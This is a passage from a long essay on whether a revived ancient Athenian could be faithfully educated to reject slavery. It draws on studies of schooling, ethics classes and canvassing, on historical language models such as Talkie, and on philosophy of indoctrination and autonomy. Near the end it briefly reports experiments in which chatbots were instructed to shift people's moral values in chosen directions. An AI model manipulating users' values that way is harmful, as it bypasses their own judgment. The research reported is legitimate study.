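China offers a cleaner test of schooling, with a very different lesson. The government introduced new high-school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, but provinces adopted them in different years. In each province, the last class to use the old books was a year ahead of the first to use the new ones. If attitudes differed between those two classes across provinces, regardless of when the books arrived, the books were a likely cause. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this pattern in *Curriculum and ideology* to see whether the reform had worked.

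*Curriculum and ideology*, a VoxEU summary by the researchers themselves, describes their survey of nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2010. Some had used new textbooks. Officials wanted students to appreciate the virtues of state-owned companies and to study the ideology of Jiang Zemin, a former Party leader, among other things. Students who had used the new textbooks thought better of how China was governed and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views on democracy also changed, but evidence about their behaviour was mixed. The students were teenagers when they used the books and went on to one of the country's best universities, so the study is weak evidence of how a forty-year-old slaveholder would respond to a modern education.

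Governments have used schools to move people's values in whichever direction they chose. The Nazi state used them to increase racial hatred, and the Chinese government used them to increase confidence in its own system. Schools today teach that slavery is wrong, and most pupils come to agree. If the Athenian agreed after a similar course, his agreement would show that the course was effective, but an effective course could also have taught him something terrible.

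### Arguments in class

University ethics courses are closer to the thought experiment, because students read both sides and can disagree with their teachers. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested one in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic with a teaching assistant for fifty minutes.

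After the class, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also checked what students bought, using 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of them. Among purchases of about five dollars or more, the share containing meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

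In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers repeated the exercise with 730 students. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent within days, and meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51 to 42 percent. Half of the students had also watched footage from inside factory farms, but they were no more likely than the others to call the meat unethical.

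These studies are some of the best evidence that moral argument can change what adults do. Giving up meat also resembles giving up slavery in one useful way, since the students had to consider losing something they enjoyed for the sake of victims they had been ignoring. Still, about half of the students in the second study did not agree with the conclusion after hearing the argument, and most of those who bought meat went on buying it. The students were also about twenty years old, and many had probably met a vegetarian. The researchers could not tell whether the article, the discussion or the teaching assistant had made the difference, so students may have been following a likeable teacher rather than the argument.

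Long study of ethics does not guarantee that people will act on their moral views. In a survey of American professors that Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60 percent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of professors outside philosophy, a difference too small to rule out chance. After fifty years of studying philosophy, the Athenian might likewise write well against slavery but still keep a slave if the law let him.

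A single lesson can have lasting effects. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave randomly chosen students at an American college a talk on how meat affects the climate and health, then tracked the students' meals for three years. The share of meals with meat fell by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of recovering. The talk consisted mostly of facts and appealed partly to the students' own health, so the study is better evidence that people act on new information than that they adopt new values.

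### Conversations with strangers

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied much shorter encounters in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In Miami, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters and talked to each for about ten minutes. They discussed recycling with some voters, as a comparison. With the others, they used a method called *deep canvassing*, in which they discussed transgender people and asked voters to describe a time when they had been judged for being different. Voters in the second group were less prejudiced afterwards, and the effect lasted at least three months.

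A larger 2020 study by the same researchers tested arguments with and without personal stories. In three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters, some of them about immigrants who were in the country illegally. Canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and avoided passing judgment, otherwise identical conversations reduced hostility for at least four months. The reduction was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, or about three percentiles for an average voter.

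A ten-minute talk is a tiny part of fifty years, so the size of its effect matters less than the difference between the two versions. The Athenian's teachers might fail to persuade him of equality until they asked about the night he thought Spartans would sell his family. But remembering his fear could also change his opinion as a mood would, without giving him better grounds for it. For his education to be faithful, it matters whether such a story helps him see something true or only makes him easier to persuade, and the experiments were not designed to test this.

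James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens read briefing papers checked by people on different sides, question experts, and talk in small groups. He and his colleagues held one near Dallas over a long weekend in 2019, with 523 American voters. Support among Republicans for sending illegal immigrants home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 percent, and support among Democrats for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent.

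These changes were far larger than any produced by doorstep conversations, and they did not all favour one party. A follow-up about a year later found that participants still differed from a comparison group in political engagement and voting. But the questions were about policy, and disagreements about policy are often about costs and consequences. A Republican could come to oppose deporting millions of people because it looked impractical, and a slaveholder could come to oppose slavery because it turned out to be unprofitable, without either of them caring more about the people concerned.

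None of the researchers compared people who had rehearsed a conclusion with people who had examined their reasons for it. They usually asked participants what they thought and, in the best cases, looked at how participants behaved. Persuasion can also move moral views in either direction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers instructed a chatbot to raise people's moral ratings of an event if the ratings started low and to lower them if they started high.

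### Language models trained on old texts

Everyone in the experiments so far was alive in the past hundred years. Since 2024, some researchers have tried to study the views of earlier people by building historical language models. A language model is an AI program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then hold a conversation. If it learns only from old text, its answers may reflect old opinions.

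Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built eighteen such models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They further trained Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, on books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches from one century at a time. They then tested the models with 5,104 questions on nineteen aspects of morality and worldview.

The models' views about the world differed more between distant centuries than between neighbouring ones, but the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of morality may have been stable throughout. But the answers could also be similar because all the models began as the same modern program, which had already been trained on a large part of the internet, and the extra training changed them too little. The researchers say that the models have a limited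 ability to reflect historical trends in values.

To avoid this problem, others train a model from scratch on old text alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest such model they know of. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several smaller models, whose training text ends at dates from 1875 to 1930. All of them are worse at predicting text written after their end date than text written before it.

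Talkie has some modern influences. A few later documents slipped into its training text, so it can give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette books, letter-writing manuals and encyclopaedias to train it to answer questions. They then refined its replies using Claude, a present-day AI model that scored them and took part in practice conversations. If Talkie politely gives way in an argument, that habit may come from the training with Claude rather than from anyone living in 1930.

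Training a model only on old text does not make it the best imitator of a period. *Chronologic* (2026) found that Talkie, which was trained this way, was only modestly good at matching the style of a chosen decade, and that recent versions of GPT-5 did better. One reason is that a model trained on a century of books may not have learned to tell the decades apart.

Nobody could currently build an Athenian this way. The main digital library of ancient and medieval Greek contains somewhat more than 100 million words, from Homer to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, less than a thousandth of the text Talkie was trained on. Very little of it comes from ordinary Athenians, and none from the two Thracians in the Athenian's house.

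In September 2026, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and elsewhere published *Time Machine Experiments*, the first controlled experiment with Talkie. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk to either Talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5, a modern model (119 people). Participants also played a game in which they guessed how their model would complete a sentence about something morally contested, such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could already support the household. They had to guess both the verdict and the reason.

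The researchers wanted to change a common belief that people used to be more moral. Before and after the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people at different times valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

| People being rated | Talkie users: before | Talkie users: after | GPT-5.5 users: before | GPT-5.5 users: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
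| 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |

Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. The share of Talkie users who thought people valued morality less now than a century ago fell from 61 percent before the session to 41 percent after it. Talkie users were more likely than the other group to say that the session had changed how they saw the past and the present, but not detectably more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values.

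The experiment tested living people, not the model. It shows that a conversation with Talkie can lower someone's opinion of 1930, at least for the few minutes before the second questionnaire, but not what a person from 1930 would think of the present. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating such a model as a person sampled from a historical population, or its answers as what people of the time believed. Those answers are extrapolated from what people wrote and libraries kept, which overrepresents the educated and well connected. The two groups also knew which kind of model they had, and the models differed in size and fluency, so the model's historical period may not account for the whole effect.

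A more useful test for the thought experiment would be to teach a historical model and see whether its moral answers changed. No published study appears to have done this through argument. An exercise in *ProgressGym* comes closest. It trains a model of one century on answers from the next century's model, and then on answers from an AI assistant. It repeats this century by century and scores the result higher if it resembles the models of later centuries.

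Training the model on different answers is more like rewriting a pupil's memory than reasoning with him, because enough training would change the model whether those answers were good or bad. Resemblance to later centuries also counts as progress in the score, so the score cannot help to decide whether the later views were better.

Arguing with a model has a different problem. Even present-day models change their stated views during a conversation, according to *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). A model like Talkie also learns nothing permanent from a chat.

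Some participants in the 2026 experiment argued with Talkie. They asked whether women were equal to men and whether every race was equal, and pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but not for particular groups. A teacher would make the same point to the Athenian. The researchers did not measure how often these arguments changed Talkie's answers. Even if they often did, the researchers would need to know whether a fluent argument for bringing slavery back changed its answers just as often.

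## When a change of values is the learner's own: education and indoctrination

If the Athenian changed his mind after every fluent argument, his agreement that slavery is wrong would mean little. Firm belief isn't enough either, because drilling can produce it. If he sincerely opposes slavery after fifty years, he could have come to that view in several ways, and only some of them would make it his own.

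### Four ways to recognise indoctrination

Philosophers of education have tried to distinguish teaching from indoctrination by looking at what the teacher teaches, how, with what aim and with what result.

One popular theory defines indoctrination by what is taught, namely an ideology, or rigid worldview about how things are or should be. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, objects that ordinary civics lessons promote democracy, which is an ideology in this sense, yet few people call them indoctrination. On a narrower version, teachers indoctrinate only when they present a disputed question as settled. Neither the Athenian's modern teachers nor the people who brought him up would then count as indoctrinating him about slavery, because hardly anyone now disputes that it is wrong, and few people in his own society disputed that it was acceptable.

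Another approach judges teaching by its method and requires teachers to give reasons that the learner can weigh. Hosts who stopped feeding the Athenian whenever he defended slavery would clearly fail this requirement. But Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena pointed out in a 2009 essay that the most flagrant indoctrinators often use arguments, including standard replies to heretics. The Athenian could memorise arguments against slavery and replies to Aristotle's defence of it, and win debates for years without wondering whether he was right. The requirement can also rule out legitimate teaching. Nobody can argue a pupil into accepting the rules of argument, and the Athenian may learn more about Thracians by befriending one than by following a proof.

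The teacher's intention matters as well. Callan and Arena write that indoctrination typically arises from a teacher's "misplaced or excessive concern" to instil particular beliefs (quoted in Pomona College's *James's Second Presentation*, 2018). The Athenian's teachers could ask themselves whether they would feel they had failed if he heard everything and still defended slavery. Most decent people would feel that way, and hoping he will agree does not make them indoctrinators. Indoctrination can also happen without anyone planning it. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) proposes looking at whole social systems in which people with authority help to close minds. Athens may have been such a system. Probably nobody set out to make the Athenian accept slavery when he was a boy, but his father, the courts and the comic playwrights all treated it as normal.

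Callan and Arena define indoctrination by its result, a closed mind. *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (Siegel, 2009) explains that, in their view, someone holds a belief closed-mindedly if emotional attachment to it leaves them unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons against it. Often the belief has become part of who they are, so doubting it feels like a threat. Minds can be more or less closed, and people can recover. Callan and Arena think closing a mind is wrong because the teacher uses their greater power to take away the learner's intellectual autonomy.

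This explains what is wrong with the memorised arguments, but it may also apply to a man who has thought carefully. After thirty years, the Athenian might be so ashamed of how he treated the two Thracians that he cannot bear to hear anyone defend slavery. Most Londoners would not listen to such a defence for long either. Ranalli's *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022) accepts that people can be indoctrinated into liberal democratic beliefs as well as fascist ones, if they also learn that it is wrong to take the alternatives seriously.

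Ranalli allows that a closed mind may be harmless when the belief is true. Pupils who have never heard the case for a flat Earth haven't lost much. But the Athenian's teachers can't justify closing his mind by saying that modern views are better, because his agreement is supposed to be evidence for that.

Siegel thinks a closed mind is a symptom of a deeper fault, a "non-evidential" style of belief, in which someone holds a belief without basing it on reasons. He adds that an open mind does not guarantee good thinking, since the Athenian could listen attentively to everyone and still be persuaded by the worst argument he heard.

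### Waking up with someone else's values

De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* discusses two of the philosopher Alfred Mele's cases in which people change without any teaching. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth, while Chuck enjoys killing and has trained himself to feel no doubts about it. One night, a team of psychologists erases Sally's values and gives her Chuck's, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over, it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but that Sally is not responsible for killing George. In the reverse case, Chuck wakes up kind and does good deeds, and many people would give him no credit for them.

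Suppose surgeons replaced the Athenian's values overnight with those of a human rights lawyer in London. He would be astonished in the morning to find slavery repulsive. But he could defend his new view well, and he would listen to objections, because the lawyer does. By Callan and Arena's standard, he would not have been indoctrinated, because his mind would be open. Yet the surgeons could just as easily have given him Chuck's values.

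Mele and others think the trouble is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these as the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. The problem would remain if a freak electromagnetic storm, rather than the psychologists, had rearranged Sally's brain in the same way, because she would have had no more say in the change.

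Harry Frankfurt disagreed. He thought that how freely people act depends on the state of their will at the time, not on how it got that way. Philosophers on his side point to religious converts and new parents, whose values can change enormously in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. People accept that a father's love for his daughter is his own, even though he never decided to feel it. But this debate is mostly about praise and blame. Even if the altered Athenian were fully responsible for his later actions, his opinion of slavery would still reflect the surgeons' choice of donor.

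The table compares five ways he might come to oppose slavery. All five lead to the same belief, so they cannot be told apart by its content.

| What happened to him | Did he get reasons? | Did anyone aim at this belief? | Is his mind still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers drilled him in arguments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surgeons replaced his values | No | Yes | Yes |
| A storm replaced his values | No | No | Yes |
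| He lived in London for ten years | A few | No | Perhaps |
| He argued freely with his teachers | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Only free argument looks clearly like education, and no single column picks it out. The ten years in London are harder to classify.

### Whether he would accept how it happened

John Christman proposed asking the person who changed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his 1991 version, in which a desire is someone's own if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. They must also be minimally rational and not deceiving themselves, and nothing may have inhibited their self-reflection. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes a 2009 version, in which the test is whether the person, after sustained reflection on how a value arose, would feel alienated from it and unable to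 fit it into an acceptable story of their life.

We could apply this test by telling the Athenian how he came to oppose slavery. In one possible history, he had dinner with the judge from Bulgaria every week, read the memoirs of former slaves and argued with a historian for two years. In another, his hosts put a drug in his wine that made him agree with whoever was talking. He would probably accept the first history and be furious about the second, which is the result we would want.

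The operation is a harder case because he might thank the surgeons afterwards for curing him, even though he would have fought them off beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2003) describes this as a regress. If manipulation can corrupt a person's values, it can also corrupt the judgment they use to approve of those values, and any further judgment they use to check that one.

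Christman excludes distorted reflection, but people may disagree about what distorts it. A Londoner would list drugs, threats and isolation. The Athenian might add the influence of women, and an Athenian law let courts set aside a will if a woman had persuaded the man to make it. Quante also thinks the later test is too weak, because it excludes only alienation so severe that someone can't present a minimally settled sense of who they are. The Athenian could feel uneasy for decades about how his hosts had influenced him and still pass the test.

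He may not see the point of the test either. As Christman notes, it is a modern idea that self-government has moral weight independent of a person's place in society or the cosmos. The Athenian may care less whether his values are his own than whether they are worthy of his family, and the bishop may think better of a belief because he got it by obeying the Church.

In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett instead argues that people are subject to a foreign will if someone changes them with an aim and by means that they would reject if they knew about them. By this standard, a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to a foreign will, even though hypnosis involves no reasoning. But a religious fundamentalist who cares more about keeping her faith than following the evidence is subject to one if someone forces her to listen to atheist arguments, however good they are.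 The bishop's teachers could therefore impose on him even if they used only rational arguments.

Garnett treats this as a matter of degree. It is worse if the learner objects strongly, if the teaching makes the intended result much more likely, and if that result is very specific. At an imaginary Indoctrination High, teachers instil a fixed set of beliefs, while at Enlightened College they want pupils to believe whatever is true and cannot reliably predict what they will conclude. By this measure, the Athenian's teachers should worry if every slaveholder they taught became an abolitionist within a year. But a predictable result may only mean that the reasons are good, as when every competent geometry class ends up believing Pythagoras's theorem. An unpredictable result may not be a good sign either, since, as Garnett observes, a brain implant that produced beliefs at random would free pupils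 from their teacher's will but leave them unable to think.

### A slaveholder among people who are certain

In the 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, Scott Alexander imagines bringing a white Southerner from the early 1800s to the present, telling him that practically everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, and letting him live here for a few years without any lessons. Alexander doubts the man would learn many new facts. The man might discover how capable Black people can be, but Southerners of the time could already have known that from Frederick Douglass, the former slave who became a famous writer and speaker. Even so, Alexander can't imagine him supporting slavery for very long.

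The man's change of mind could be conformity. The post's title refers to Solomon Asch, a psychologist who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched another. When everybody else in the room, all secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, the real participants went along with it about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers in private. But the man's change of mind could also be insight. In the South, almost everyone he respected had a reply to the abolitionists, and he may never have considered their arguments for long enough to see their strength. Living among people who find slavery unthinkable might let him do that.

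In the *return test*, Alexander imagines the man going home. If he soon agreed with his old neighbours again, he had probably only been conforming, but if he remained a little wiser than they were, he had probably learned something.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the test could tell us. Suppose a hundred slaveholders come to oppose slavery while living in the present, then return to their own time. Forty understood why slavery is wrong, forty were going along with their neighbours, and twenty had been drilled to oppose it. After they return, 30 of those who understood, 4 of the conformists and 18 of the drilled still oppose slavery.

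| Why he opposed slavery | Before going home | Still opposed at home |
|---|---|---|
| He understood what was wrong with it | 40 | 30 |
| He was conforming | 40 | 4 |
| Teachers had drilled him | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 52 |

The share who understood rises from 40 percent to about 58 percent (30 of 52). Most conformists have dropped out, but nearly all the drilled men remain, because drilling makes beliefs hard to shift. Many of the Germans who kept the anti-Semitism of their Nazi schooldays for half a century, in a country that condemned it, would have passed a test like this.

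Ten men who did understand also fail the test. At home they would own slaves again, and their neighbours might ruin or attack an abolitionist. Some might give in to temptation or fear even though they remembered what they had learned, so we would need to know what they thought in private.

The Southerner's old view may have been conformity too, in which case neither opinion shows what he would think on reflection.

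Nobody could run the test on the Athenian, because his city no longer exists and giving him slaves to see whether he keeps them would harm the people enslaved. Alexander suggests that a clever Southerner might get the same benefit at home by imagining a world where everyone was certain that slavery was terrible. He tried this himself, imagining he had woken from a simulation and learned that everyone in the real world condemned one of his views. He thought he would still defend abortion but would have little to say in defense of eating meat.

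His readers' responses show how unreliable this is. One had supported abortion rights until he imagined defending them to a society that disagreed. Another imagined a society that accepted infanticide, and found that he could only express horror. Rejecting infanticide is on the test list, so being unable to defend a view to people who confidently reject it can't show that the view is wrong. Alexander once dreamed that God told him Christianity was true, which felt obvious until he woke up and found it just as obvious that he had been dreaming.

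### Choosing values one does not yet have

All these tests rely on someone's judgment, and the Athenian may be unable to judge the new values until he has them. L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) illustrates this problem with the choice of whether to accept a painless bite that would make you a vampire for ever. Your friends have all accepted, and they say that they love it but that no human can understand what it is like. You can't compare the two lives in advance, and your friends' advice reflects the preferences they have as vampires. Paul thinks that choices such as having a first child have the same structure, and *Transformative Education* (Paul and Quiggin, 2021) argues that a successful university education does too.

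The Athenian would be in this position if his teachers told him that every Greek who had finished their course was glad of it. Those Greeks now have the values the course gave them, so he could reasonably reply that their approval is to be expected. Paul's advice is to decide whether he wants to discover who he will become. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, calls this answer surprising, since it seems people can rationally refuse to become vampires because of what they already value. The Athenian could likewise refuse the course because he is proud of being a master.

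But Paul is writing about what a life is like for the person living it, and she sets morality aside. Whether slavery is wrong does not depend on how it feels to believe that it is. The Athenian can learn much about what slavery did to the two Thracians before he knows what it would be like to care about them.

He would still need a way to come to care. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that he could not do this just by deciding to approve of a new value, because he can only approve of it on the basis of values he already has. Checking his values for consistency isn't enough either. If he finds no relevant difference between Greek and Thracian captives, he may conclude that he ought to care about both and still not care about the Thracians.

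Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old values, it was already implicit in them and the person has not really changed. If it doesn't follow from them, the change is not the person's own doing. She answers that people can *aspire* to a value they only partly grasp. Someone who takes a music class may not yet enjoy the symphonies, but suspects that they contain something worth hearing. Callard calls the student's reason for taking the class *proleptic*, because it rests partly on something the student cares about now and partly on a value that only the later, more musical person will fully appreciate. The student tries to live up to that later person.

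The Athenian might notice that the judge talks to cleaners and ministers in the same way, and admire this without knowing why. At first he copies the judge because he wants to be a good guest-friend. He gets it wrong, feels that he is missing something, and keeps trying. If he eventually finds that he respects the cleaners, Callard would say that he had changed his values himself, even if teachers helped him.

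*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that a proleptic reason only joins a reason the person has to one they lack. The Athenian's wish to be a good guest is his own, but it is not yet a reason to respect cleaners. People can also aspire to bad values. A cult recruit may struggle sincerely to become the kind of believer he admires, and he will be guided by a later self who approves of everything the cult did to him.

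Alasdair MacIntyre offered a way to compare values without relying on the later self's approval. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that people reason within traditions, each with its own standards, and that a tradition can fail by those standards, though its members can sometimes repair it. Aristotle mentions an old law in the city of Cyme under which an accuser could prove a murder by producing enough witnesses from his own family. A review of MacIntyre's book in *The New York Review of Books* describes how the citizens might give up this law because it relied on bad evidence and did not fit their other principles of justice.

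Sometimes, however, people can't solve the problem with the ideas they have. A rival tradition may then solve it and explain why they were stuck. MacIntyre thought this gave them a reason, by their own standards, to adopt the rival. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* describes such a conversion as a move towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

Slavery fits this pattern fairly well. Aristotle could not find a reliable way to tell the people he called natural slaves from free people. A modern teacher can explain why. War and the slave trade decided who became a slave, and the servile behaviour Aristotle saw was largely how people act when a master can beat them. An Athenian who had puzzled over the same problem could recognise this as a better answer without first adopting modern values.

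But he would need to have already recognised the problem. If Bernard Williams was right that most Greeks considered slavery merely necessary, they had no theory of natural slavery that could be refuted. Few of them saw any problem with the position of women. The comparison could also favour the Greeks. MacIntyre rejected Aristotle's defence of slavery, but he thought that modern morality was itself in crisis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes his earlier book *After Virtue* (1981) as an attack on a culture in which people use moral language to manipulate one another, and says that he recommended Aristotle's ethics instead. After reading the book, the Athenian might offer to teach Greek ethics to his modern teachers.

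MacIntyre also thought that people can compare two traditions properly only if they know the rival one from the inside, like a second first language. After a few decades in London, the Athenian would know modern morality that way, while most of his teachers would know Greek morality only from books.

### A working definition

Faithful education is teaching whose result expresses the learner's own values, improved by the learner's own standards and not by the teacher's wishes. For the Athenian, this means that:

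- the teaching works through his ability to examine what he learns, and does not bypass it with drugs, surgery, threats or drilling;
- he knows what his teachers hope for and how they are trying to achieve it, and he accepts this both during his education and afterwards;
- he can explain why the new view is better using standards he started with, or standards he acquired in ways that also meet these conditions;
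- he can still state the best case for his old view, and would return to it if he came to find that case stronger.

Education that meets the definition can still have a bad result. Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula could receive a perfectly faithful education and remain as cruel as before.

It also leaves some cases undecided. The bishop may refuse to hear any argument against his faith. Teaching him anyway would break the condition that he accept the teaching, but if his teachers respect his refusal, they will not learn what he would have thought had he heard the arguments. They could wait for him to change his mind, but he may never do so if he avoids everything that could make him doubt.

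Or suppose the Athenian has a daughter in London, and by the time she is twelve he can no longer believe that women should be kept out of public life. Nobody manipulated him, and he is glad of the change. But he can't trace it to any of his old standards, only to his love for her. He may have learned something true about women by loving her, or he may only have become partial to her and her friends.

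The man whose values the surgeons replaced might also spend fifty years reading, arguing and looking for reasons to change back. If he found none, he would have examined his values far more thoroughly than most people examine the ones they got from their parents, but he would have done so with a mind the surgeons had altered.

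## How the education would have to be designed

Nobody would hire the surgeons to teach the Athenian, but ordinary teachers can also put their own values into a pupil, often without meaning to. A faithful education has to prevent this. It also has to be a *safe education*, one that does not break, coerce or irreversibly alter the learner, and does not endanger other people who rely on its result. A plan for it might have eight parts:

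1. He recovers and agrees to be taught.
2. He learns the language and gets a life that does not depend on his teachers.
3. He learns facts before anyone offers him moral conclusions.
4. He spends time with the kinds of people he used to leave out.
5. He hears capable people argue for rival views, including his own.
6. He thinks things over alone and with people from his own time.
7. He can stop at any point.
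8. He gives a final judgement.

Nobody has taught a revived person, so the evidence about what could go wrong comes from soldiers, volunteers in experiments, and a few people whose lives were a little like a revived person's would be.

### Recovery and independence

In August 1911 a starving man came down from the hills near Oroville, California. He was the last of the Yahi. Settlers had killed most of his people, and he had spent most of his life hiding with the few survivors. Anthropologists called him Ishi and gave him a room in their museum in San Francisco, where he earned a wage as a janitor and showed visitors how to make arrowheads. When a government agent offered him the chance to leave, he chose to stay. He died of tuberculosis in 1916.

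Ishi's death is a good reason for doctors to see the Athenian before teachers do, since the Athenian would be exposed to many diseases new to him. Ishi's decision to stay shows a problem with consent. He seems to have liked his hosts, but everyone else he knew was dead. The Athenian would be just as alone, and in his first weeks he might agree to anything that kept people talking to him. His hosts should therefore ask for his consent when he is well and again after a year, when he knows what the course involves and has friends outside it.

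By then he should also be able to say no without losing his home. American rules on research in prisons address a similar problem by requiring an assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part, because someone who hopes for release can hardly refuse. The Athenian's hosts could set up a trust that guarantees him a flat, medical care and fifty years of income, whatever he says about slavery. They could also pay for a lawyer who answers only to him.

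A revived ancient Greek would depend on his interpreters. An interpreter who softens an insult, or picks the kinder of two words for "slave", would affect what he learns. The American Foreign Service Institute allows about 1,100 hours of classes for diplomats learning modern Greek. If English is about as hard for him, a year of steady work might let him check what his teachers say. Until then, he would need at least two interpreters who work separately.

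### Facts first

Early lessons should cover things he can check for himself, such as how a power loom works, what children in Thrace learn at school and how much a free labourer gets done in a day. If his teachers began by telling him that slavery is wrong, he would know which facts they wanted him to find, and he might agree out of politeness or resist out of pride.

The Athenian may also be too impressed by what modern people can do to check what they teach him. In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had grown tired of feeding his crew. According to his son's account, Columbus knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming. He told the islanders that God was angry and would darken the moon, and when the eclipse came they brought food again. His prediction was right, but it had no bearing on whether they should feed his crew. The Athenian could make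 the same mistake if he watched a surgeon restart someone's heart and then accepted modern moral views because of it.

The best protection is to teach the revived person how the machines work and what people have done with them. Germany, for example, built the V-2, the first rocket to reach space, with slave labour from concentration camps. His teachers should also include facts that embarrass their own side. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, which an Athenian might point out if a Londoner told him that slavery was over. A critic of modern morals should have the right to add lessons to the syllabus, because teachers who state only true facts can still mislead a student by leaving others out.

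### The people he left out

Meeting people usually reduces prejudice against them. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies of contact between groups in 2006 and found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced. But this could also be because prejudiced people avoid contact. Randomised experiments can rule that out. In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and two colleagues found only 27 that measured the effects at least a day later. None tested racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over twenty-five, the case that matters most for the Athenian.

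The Athenian might also like the people he meets without changing his view of anyone else. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa assigned Christian footballers displaced by Islamic State to teams that were all Christian or partly Muslim. Players on the mixed teams were more likely to sign up for a mixed team again and to train with Muslims six months later. They were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul. The Athenian could likewise treat the judge from Bulgaria as a guest-friend and still see nothing wrong with buying a Thracian he had never met.

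His teachers should therefore introduce him to many people, including some he will not find charming. He needs to meet survivors of forced labour, women who have held power over men, and people whose disabilities will always prevent them from arguing a case in court. Otherwise he may learn to respect only people who resemble a clever Greek. To avoid treating these people as mere teaching materials, the teachers should recruit paid volunteers, tell them what he believes, and leave them as free to quit as he is.

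### Advocates for both sides

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear an opponent's arguments from those who believe them, not only from their own teachers. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth support this. Groups thought more creatively about a problem when a member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. A modern professor who presents the case for slavery without believing it may do it badly without noticing.

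It would be better to revive a few more Greeks, such as a follower of Aristotle who believes in natural slavery and Alcidamas, who did not. The advocates on both sides should be equally clever and equally well looked after, and the Athenian should be able to replace anyone who argues his side poorly. A strong case for slavery is less dangerous than it sounds, because English law will not let him own anyone, whatever he concludes.

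The order of speakers matters because order affects even experts' judgements. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers with doctorates pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's, and also affected which general principles they later said they accepted. In a second study, asking people to pause and reflect did not remove the effect. Tossing a coin would be a fair way to decide who speaks first, but it would take repeated trials to find out whether the order had decided the Athenian's opinion.

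Status is also hard to ignore. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, a man in a laboratory coat told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were secretly fake. In one well-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers gave the strongest shock. None of the 20 volunteers did so in another version, where two experimenters openly disagreed about whether to continue. Teachers who contradict one another in front of the Athenian might protect him from deferring to them better than teachers who modestly ask him to think for himself.

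### What a short conversation can do

Two studies from April 2026 show how quickly a learner can adopt a teacher's moral outlook. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. One reasoned from moral rules, such as the rule against harming one person to help others, and the other looked for the option that would do the most good overall.

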